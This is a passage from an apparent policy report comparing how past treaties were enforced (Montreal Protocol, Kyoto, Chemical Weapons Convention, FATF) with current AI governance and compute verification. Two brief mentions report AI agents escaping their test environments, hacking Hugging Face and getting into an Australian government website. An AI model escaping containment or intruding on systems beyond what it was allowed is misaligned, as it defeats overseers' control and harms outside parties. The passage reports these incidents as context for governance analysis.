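On this scale, trade and finance treaties worked. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable intended effect, and some may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, link the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments join such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for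 ignoring them. They also link the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 treaty that preceded the WTO, to less child labour, although the agreement does not regulate it.

The researchers also compared complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules and enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, in treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman adds that studies of ratification found much smaller effects than studies of signing, and that studies of entry into force found none. He concludes that treaties work more through socialisation than through legal obligation. Governments may instead change their policies first and sign afterwards, as von Stein suspected of the countries that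 accepted the IMF's rule on payments.

Pooling such different studies has drawbacks. A z-statistic reflects the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. With four times as much data, the standard error typically halves, so the z-statistic for the same effect doubles. Trade may therefore look more responsive to treaties than torture does, because governments record trade in detail every year but hide torture. Treaties that nearly every state has joined are also hard to study this way, because few non-members remain for comparison.

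The finding about penalties has another weakness. *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (2006) argues that the nature of a problem shapes both the design of a treaty and the results by which researchers judge it. Governments may accept penalties mainly where they already want to cooperate, and researchers would then credit the penalties for results that came from the problem being easy. The selection bias that von Stein debated with Simmons and Hopkins affects most of these studies too. The review gives good reason to doubt that a treaty without penalties will change much, but it can't show that adding penalties would rescue a failing treaty.

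### Why states joined the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. The parties banned imports of the main CFCs from non-parties in January 1990 and banned exports to non-parties in January 1993. The bans gave non-parties a reason to join and removed the incentive to move a factory to a non-party and sell its CFCs back to the parties.

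Poorer countries needed help as well. China and India refused to join until richer parties agreed in 1990 to create a Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It has since approved more than $4 billion in funding. Developing countries also got an extra ten years to meet the early limits.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a committee of ten parties deals with states that fall behind on their obligations, including those that report themselves. It recommends help first, and the full meeting of the parties can then issue a caution or suspend a state's trading rights. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties limited its exports and backed financial aid, and donors paid to close its last CFC factories by the end of 2000.

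The problem was also easier than most. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they were developing substitutes. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that complying with the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion over the long term and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. Even acting alone, the country would have gained over $1.3 trillion. The US government therefore needed no threat to comply, and it had a strong reason to get other countries to join.

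### How scientists caught the CFC-11 cheats

The Montreal Protocol relies on governments to report how much they produce. According to those reports, production of CFC-11, a chemical used to make foam, had stopped by the start of 2010. Scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall faster and faster, even though old foam and cooling equipment would keep leaking it. But by 2013 the concentration was falling more slowly, according to the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency (NOAA, 2021), apparently because someone was making CFC-11 again.

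NOAA scientists and their colleagues published the discovery in May 2018. They estimated that annual CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012. That July the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using the chemical in foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. EIA's *Major Climate Win* (2021) wrongly gives the 25% as a rise in the chemical's concentration in the air instead of its emissions.

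Scientists used wind models and measurements from monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma to trace at least 40 to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei (Inside Climate News, *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant's Mysterious Rise to East China*). They could not locate the source of the rest, partly because many regions had no stations nearby.

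China announced new inspections and tougher enforcement. Global emissions fell from about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, close to the 2008–2012 average. About 60% of that decline came from eastern China, according to Science News' *A drop in CFC emissions puts the hole in the ozone layer*. In NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*, the scientist Stephen Montzka says the treaty appears to have passed "a major test".

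However, the cheating went on for about five years before anyone announced it, and the scientists who caught it were not treaty inspectors. Production in eastern China may have begun to fall before the announcement, so publicity may not explain the whole decline. The parties never suspended China's trading rights. They have since tried to extend atmospheric monitoring to regions that lack it.

### Why Canada could leave Kyoto

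The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it and promised a 6% cut, but by 2009 its emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level. In December 2011 Canada gave a year's notice of withdrawal, which took effect 16 days before the period ended. Its environment minister said that staying would mean spending about C$14 billion on other countries' emission credits.

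Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a 30% penalty, and could not sell credits in the meantime. If it exceeded its limit by 20 million tonnes, it would owe 26 million. But each country had to agree to its own limit for the next period, so it could ask for one that was 26 million tonnes higher, or refuse any limit at all. Other countries lost nothing and did not withhold anything from the country that broke its limit.

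The economist Scott Barrett explained the difference between the two treaties in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He argued that a treaty between sovereign states has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving, no outsider gains by joining, and the members would not be better off waiving a punishment when it is due.

Suppose ten identical countries can each spend 2.5 on cutting pollution, and each country's cut brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten. A country acting alone would spend 2.5 to gain 1, so it does nothing. If all ten acted, each would gain 7.5. But the only stable treaty has three members, who gain 0.5 each. If one left, the other two would lose money by continuing, so they would stop. A fourth country would not join, because it already gets 3 for free and would gain only 1.5 as a member.

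Now suppose trade with each of the other countries is worth 0.5 a year, and members refuse to trade with outsiders. The table shows what a member gets, including from trade, if it stays or leaves.

| Members before the decision | Stay, no trade ban | Leave, no trade ban | Stay, trade ban | Leave, trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
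| 10 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 12.0 | 9.0 |

Without the trade ban, a country always gains by leaving a treaty with four or more members. With the ban, it gains by leaving a small treaty but not one with eight or more members. A trade ban therefore works only after enough countries have joined, so the Montreal Protocol's drafters delayed its entry into force until at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. The threat of a ban is also credible, because when one of ten members leaves, each of the other nine loses only 0.5 in trade by shutting it out.

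Kyoto's negotiators could not easily have copied the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. Few products contain CFCs, but making almost anything emits carbon dioxide, so a similar ban would have covered most of world trade and hurt the countries imposing it. A narrower version may be possible. In January 2026 the EU began applying a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods.

Kyoto also shows why a treaty shouldn't be judged by compliance. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part fully had met their targets, nine of them by acquiring credits from abroad. Much of the reduction came from the collapse of industry in the former Soviet bloc, most of it before the treaty existed. Global carbon dioxide emissions still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

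### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapons. Its members declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. They also limit trade in some relevant chemicals with states outside the convention. By 2023 they had destroyed every declared stockpile.

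The convention provides challenge inspections to address undeclared weapons. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the target has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection only if 31 of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. No permanent member of the Security Council has a veto. The target may still protect unrelated secrets, and it can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site.

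On paper, this is a far stronger power than the IAEA has in Iran, but no state used it in the convention's first 28 years. A government that asked for an inspection would risk revealing its intelligence sources, provoking a demand for an inspection in return, and embarrassing itself if the inspectors found nothing. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some cheating, but there is no good way to tell.

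The convention helped remove weapons chemicals from Syria even though its government lied. In August 2013 a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people by the American estimate. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention on 14 September. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014 foreign ships had taken them away to be destroyed abroad. Inspectors could not have removed the chemicals by themselves, and air strikes alone would probably not have destroyed them all.

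President Bashar al-Assad's government kept part of its chemical weapons programme and continued to use sarin and chlorine. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over these attacks, and late that year Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN–OPCW team that identified who was responsible. The OPCW's members got around the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. By January 2026 its investigators had named those responsible for seven attacks, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* (2026). The members also suspended Syria's right to vote in the OPCW in 2021, but this did Assad very little harm.

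The inspectors' access improved only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 OPCW experts found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with materials and documents. That August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, which were unfilled, according to Defence24. Syria's UN envoy calls this the first destruction of chemical weapons material on Syrian soil in more than a decade (Infobae, *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad*, 2026). Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the new government has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents, and that in early November 2026 inspectors identified more equipment they think Assad's forces used for chemical weapons.

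By September the OPCW had resolved only seven of the 26 questions it had raised about Syria's original declaration. Russia still disputes the OPCW's findings, and its ambassador accuses the organisation of working to incriminate the former government (The National, *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era*, 2026). But the undeclared bombs found in May are strong evidence that Assad's declaration was false.

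### How FATF's lists move banks

The G7 group of rich democracies founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its 40 recommendations on money laundering and the financing of terrorism are not legally binding, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed themselves to them. Some proposals for governing AI use FATF as a model.

Officials from other countries evaluate each government's laws and how well they work. If the results are poor and do not improve, FATF's members can put the country on a public "grey list" and agree an action plan with its government. A separate "blacklist" names the most serious cases. Banks then do much of the enforcing. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that American banks' legal duties come from domestic law, and that grey-listing does not oblige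 them to apply extra checks to every customer linked to the country. But they have to assess the risk of foreign business, and a listing is an obvious warning sign. Some banks ask for more documents, delay payments or end a relationship that no longer seems worth the trouble.

In a 2021 IMF working paper, the economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Other estimates are lower. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki examined international payment messages in 2016 and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments but sent about as many as before. A 2017 study by Olga Balakina and colleagues found no general effect of blacklisting on bank flows. Listed countries often have other problems that put investors off, so the 7.6%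 figure is better evidence that the cost can be large than of its exact size.

Governments respond to being listed by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). After FATF listed Côte d'Ivoire in October 2024, the country tightened its supervision of banks, improved access to information on who owns companies and prosecuted more financial crime. FATF removed it two years later, after inspectors visited to check the reforms, as allAfrica reports in *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were generally quicker than others to make the financing of terrorism a crime.

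It is less clear whether these laws stop much crime. Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime, estimated in 2020 that the worldwide system against money laundering disrupts less than 0.1% of criminal finances. His estimate is rough because criminals hide their finances, but it shows that a country can satisfy the evaluators without greatly reducing the crime.

Critics also complain that the burden falls on weaker states. The grey list had 22 names in February 2026, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list*. After changes in June and October it had 18, including Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen but no large rich economy. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* quotes FATF's president saying that 84% of assessed outcomes in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness. This may reflect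 real weaknesses, but a government that can't pay enough trained investigators has little chance of fixing them quickly. In October 2026 FATF agreed to introduce tailored assessments for such countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

Membership gives only partial protection, since FATF has listed both Turkey and South Africa. But FATF decides by consensus, so a powerful government with a few allies is hard to list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but has not listed the country, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. The blacklist has not made Iran or North Korea comply, because both were already largely cut off from international banking.

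### What the successes share

The Montreal Protocol and FATF both threatened something governments and companies wanted, and others gave up little to apply the pressure. Members of the protocol gave up trade with a shrinking number of outsiders. A bank that drops a few risky customers may save money, so FATF does not need to persuade anyone to make a sacrifice. Kyoto's members had no such benefit to withhold, and the OPCW could take away only Syria's vote.

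Linking an obligation to trade is not enough by itself to change behaviour. In *Pursuing Environmental and Social Objectives through Trade Agreements*, Francois, Hoekman and colleagues examined clauses on labour, the environment and political rights in the trade agreements of more than 180 countries, and found no consistent improvement in those areas. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were more direct, because they applied to the same chemicals the treaty was meant to eliminate. Similarly, FATF's lists affect the same banking system that its standards regulate.

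Both arrangements also gave states a realistic way to comply. The Multilateral Fund paid for new equipment, and a country on the grey list knows which reforms will get it off. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, likewise conclude from 147 articles that success depends partly on tools other than rules. Money and advice helped countries such as Russia in the 1990s, which lacked the means to comply, but would not have helped with Assad, who wanted to keep his weapons.

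Evidence of violations also mattered. FATF's evaluators need a government's cooperation, but a country can be listed for refusing it. Air samples from South Korea and Japan revealed CFC-11 production in China without anyone entering a Chinese factory. The illegal producers were private companies breaking Chinese law, however, and Beijing could close them without giving up anything it valued. The case does not show what the other parties would have done if the Chinese government had ordered the production itself.

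## What have states agreed on advanced AI, and is any of it enforceable?

In December 2026, no international treaty devoted to AI was in force. States have written one, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, but by late October only the European Union had ratified it. Governments have also set up a scientific panel and a forum at the UN, signed voluntary codes and declarations, and announced a dialogue between the United States and China. None of these arrangements includes inspectors, a court or penalties.

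| Arrangement | Who has committed | To what | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention (2024) | The EU; 20 other signatories have not ratified | Making AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A conference of the parties, using their own reports | Talks between the parties |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | No state | Nothing beyond discussion | Nobody | Nothing |
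| US–China dialogue and incident channel (2026) | The United States and China | Meeting, and contacting each other about serious incidents | Each side for itself | Nothing specified |
| Shenzhen understanding (2026) | The United States and China, by the American account | Keeping humans involved in military decisions | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Companies that choose to take part | Eleven commitments, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour | Readers of the companies' own reports | Nothing directly |
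| World AI Cooperation Organization, as China proposed it in 2025 | Future members | Cooperation on technology and rules | No inspectors proposed | No penalties proposed |

### A treaty four ratifications short

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a way to challenge decisions that rely on AI. Under Article 1, each party chooses its own laws or other measures and adjusts them to the severity and likelihood of harm, so two governments could pass very different laws and both comply (Council of Europe, 2024).

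The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from the Council's members. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, in May, and the EU is not a Council of Europe member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from states that are. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, which leaves 15 likely candidates for those three. The treaty will enter into force at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it can't do so before February 2027.

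The convention's exemptions cover much of what worries people about frontier AI. It doesn't cover national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although these must still respect international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) adds that the convention's rules on risk concern AI systems in general. Eight of the governments it studied negotiated or signed the convention, but none took on a duty aimed at general-purpose models as a result.

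Public authorities and companies acting for them must follow the convention's rules. For all other companies, including the developers of most frontier models, each party can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU declared that it would meet the obligation through its AI Act, the 2024 law regulating AI across the bloc. Any penalty there would therefore come from EU law, which lets the European Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

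Once the convention is in force, each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and at intervals after that. Parties that disagree about what it requires must settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful method they both accept. The Hungarian business site Portfolio stresses in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) that the conference is neither a court nor a sanctioning authority. The conference could gradually build shared expectations about what the rules mean, but a party that dislikes them can leave on about three months' notice.

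The European Court of Human Rights has stronger powers and has used them in a case about AI. In July 2023 it ruled that Russia had violated a man's rights by using facial recognition to find and arrest him after he staged a solo protest on the Moscow metro. The court's judgments bind Council of Europe members whether or not they join the AI convention. But it hears complaints only about what a state did or failed to prevent, and Russia had left the court's system by the time of the ruling.

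Portfolio reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the AI convention "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form but so far mainly expresses support for an idea. A government that signs gets credit immediately and can put off changing its laws. Poirier and Hoffman suspect something similar of human rights treaties. The delay also has a more innocent explanation, since ratification can require a parliamentary vote and new legislation, and two years is not long for a treaty. Until they ratify, signatories have a limited duty not to defeat the convention's purpose.

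### What the UN's AI bodies can do

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The EU's speaker welcomed the consensus behind them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel's 40 experts assess the risks, opportunities and impact of non-military AI and present their work at each session of the Dialogue. Companies, academics and campaigners can join governments there to discuss cooperation and compare practices. Neither body can give orders to states or companies, and the panel has no right to demand a developer's records.

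The panel can still influence governments through what it publishes. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 the panel described how a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's members include two Americans and two Chinese, so neither government can easily dismiss its work as a rival's propaganda. But for facts about a company's internal systems, the panel depends on what the company and outside investigators disclose.

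The United States went along with the panel's creation but voted against the appointment of its 40 members in February 2026. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with only Paraguay joining the United States. According to AP (2026), the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the UN had neither the authority nor the expertise for such a panel and that the selection had not been transparent. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States had sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote.

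American policy on military AI changed in the same way. The United States voted for an Assembly resolution on the subject in 2024 but opposed a similar one at the next session, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation's explanation that it feared a first step towards "centralized control over a critical technology". In November 2026 governments postponed UN talks on regulating AI weapons until 2028, according to the Russian news site 72news.

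### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese companies develop most of the world's frontier models, so an agreement between these two governments could matter more than a treaty among a hundred others. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what either side would have to tell the other, so a government that didn't disclose an incident would not be breaking any clear commitment.

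The channel could still be useful. If an AI agent built by an American company broke into a Chinese power network during a test, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. In the repeated game described earlier, such false alarms could end cooperation between two states that had both kept their word. But a hotline doesn't help if one side refuses to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

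Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House stated in writing that Biden and Xi wanted humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

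A spoken promise can be binding. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given orally to a Danish diplomat. But the minister had written down what he said, so the judges knew what he had promised. The only public account of the Shenzhen understanding is Bessent's summary, which doesn't show whether either president meant to take on a legal duty.

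The wording is also loose. An officer who spends ten seconds approving each target a computer suggests is as "involved" as one who checks the evidence for an hour. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Neither side can inspect how the other's officers make decisions, so a breach would be hard to prove even if the wording were precise.

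### Codes, declarations and China's proposed organisation

States have also adopted non-binding declarations on frontier AI. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to study the risks together but did not commit to any limits. In February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration from a summit in Paris.

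The G7's Hiroshima code of October 2023 sets out eleven voluntary commitments for companies that develop advanced models. Since February 2025, companies have been able to publish reports on how they carry out these commitments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that such a report could serve as evidence in court of how careful a company was. For example, if a developer reported testing every model for dangerous behaviour and then released one untested, a person harmed by that model could use the report against it. Any enforcement would come from a national court, and only if its own law allowed the claim.

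China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat. He presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share technology, especially with developing countries. Its founding treaty could give it binding powers over its members, as the International Civil Aviation Organization's does, but Li's plan did not mention inspections or penalties. A country that wanted access to Chinese models and training might still have good reason to join, and might be reluctant to offend China.

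### Who should make the rules?

In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Many governments wanted some form of international control. On 21 September, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a joint statement, reproduced in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 initial signatories were the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France were not among them, though the statement remained open to others.

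The Call for Control proposes that companies accept mandatory testing before they release a model and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It also proposes that governments coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and it urges UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The signatories promised no money or legislation and proposed no penalties, so the statement gives other states nothing to enforce. It does show that a fairly varied group of governments would consider a body that carries out verification as well as hosting discussions.

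Two days later France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Council that the race between AI companies was "the product of choices". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for international cooperation. France argued that AI puts dangerous expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry within more people's reach, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace. If the Council accepted that, it could in theory impose duties on every state, as it did in resolution 1540, but the United States and China could each veto such a resolution.

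Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a global control system. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports his argument that the American people's representatives will regulate AI on their behalf and that other countries should do the same for their own people. He saw no reason to pause development. The Indian Express reports that he also told the Council that international bodies should help countries build their own expertise, because governments can't govern a technology they don't understand. Lovelace had earlier expressed concern that authoritarian governments would use such bodies to spread surveillance.

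The great advantage of national regulation over everything in the table is that a government can fine a company in its territory, or order it to stop, without asking any other state. The United States has that power over most leading developers. But American regulation does less to address other countries' fears. Australia's prime minister said on the day of the meeting that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June, and Australian voters have no say in American law. Trump has argued that the United States needs no new rules specifically for AI. If Congress and the president don't regulate, other states have to rely on existing American law and the companies' own caution.

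China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for equal attention to development and security. According to the Russian technology site CNews, he warned that opposing this would help certain major powers preserve their lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". China can point to its own rules, which require companies to label content made by AI. Its approach also appeals to poorer countries that fear losing access to the technology. Equal access would also serve China's interests by weakening American efforts to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies.

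States that support UN rules may still reject inspections. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that China can't accept verification that would give outsiders access to its models' confidential weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and training methods. It also argues that the United States has no reason to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. Chatham House concludes that enforceable agreements are currently politically untenable for both countries and that serious governance may emerge only after a crisis.

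The record partly supports this. The UN Security Council passed resolution 1373 after the September 2001 attacks, and the IAEA strengthened its inspections after finding Iraq's secret programme. The Montreal Protocol is a partial exception, because governments agreed on it before most of the expected harm had occurred. But Chatham House seems too pessimistic in describing discussions as at a standstill, since the incident channel shows that the two governments can reach narrow agreements when neither has to reveal much.

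The UN and Barbados brought governments together again at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres, in the last months of his term, called on member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", which he described as a common foundation for safety. He did not specify what the framework would contain or whether it would be binding. In a video message, President Emmanuel Macron promoted a separate French initiative, the Paris Call for AI Security, which he said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

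Unlike the others, Macron wanted to make agreement to the Paris Call's principles a condition for market access, according to dpa-AFX. Companies that refused would lose customers, much as countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost trade. France could not do this alone, because the EU controls access to its single market. A rule that shut out the leading American models would also invite retaliation, and somebody would have to check whether the companies that agreed to the principles followed them.

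### A divided vote in November

The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every UN member, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI in late November 2026. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. The draft backs the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, and calls for wider access to AI and for preventing a few countries and companies from monopolising it. The vote was 79 to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant reports 42.

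China, India and Brazil voted in favour. The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western governments of using tricks to delay important decisions. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue.

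The result is weak evidence that support has collapsed since February, when 117 states approved the panel's members, because the two votes were on different questions and many governments were judging Russia's text and the way Russia had introduced it. Norway, Canada and Australia all opposed the draft two months after their leaders had signed the Call for Control. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. If approved, it would become a recommendation that no state has to follow.

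## Is an AI agreement easier or harder to enforce than earlier ones?

Some limits on AI would be easier to enforce than most earlier agreements. The largest data centres are hard to hide, a handful of companies make the chips inside them, and governments can act quickly against AI companies at home. Other limits would be harder to enforce because smaller facilities look like ordinary buildings, the theft of a model can go unnoticed when the thief only copies it, and AI may improve a great deal while an international body decides how to respond. On balance, an AI agreement looks harder to enforce than a nuclear one, mainly because a state that cheats might gain a lead that later punishment could not reverse.

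### What inspectors could find

Developers train frontier models by running thousands of specialised chips together for months. The chips draw power and give off heat, so inspectors have something physical to look for, as they do with uranium or missiles.

How much they would find depends on the size of the facility. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures size in H100s, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW) and need cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of that size. One thousand need only the kind of chillers that hospitals and hotels use. One hundred fit inside a 12-metre container.

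Whether a hidden facility matters depends on the agreement's limit on training computation. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while some treaty proposals would ban only training runs above 10²⁷. The times in this table assume that each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak speed.

| H100s | Power | What an observer would notice | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
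|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing unusual | 8 years | About 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Ordinary commercial chillers | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too big for the building | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large industrial site | 3 days | 10 months |

A state would need about 100,000 hidden chips to exceed the higher limit within a year, but 10,000 to exceed the lower one in a month. One proposal would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a threshold that 1,000 chips could reach in a month.

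There is little evidence on what satellites can detect. Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten say that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a state put its chips in a factory that already used a lot of power, electricity records would be much less useful for finding them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with deliberate concealment, no one could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

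Sales records help narrow the search. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Most of these probably belong to many small owners, but a million is ten times what the largest facility in the table would hold.

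### Checking a declared data centre

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know what its chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a method like the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. The owner logs everything the chips do, and inspectors check that the unexplained chip time is too short for a banned training run.

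Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, which comes to 7.2 million chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 6.9 million. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for all but 300,000 chip-hours, the owner can't have carried out such a run there. But if 24 data centres each had 300,000 unconfirmed chip-hours, a run of that size could have been split among them.

Inspectors would test the log by rerunning some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Building such computers would be difficult, because each government would fear that the other had tampered with them or would use them to steal its models. A cruder alternative is to slow the connections between groups of chips, so that, for example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. The chips could still run models for users, but they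 could not efficiently join a large training run.

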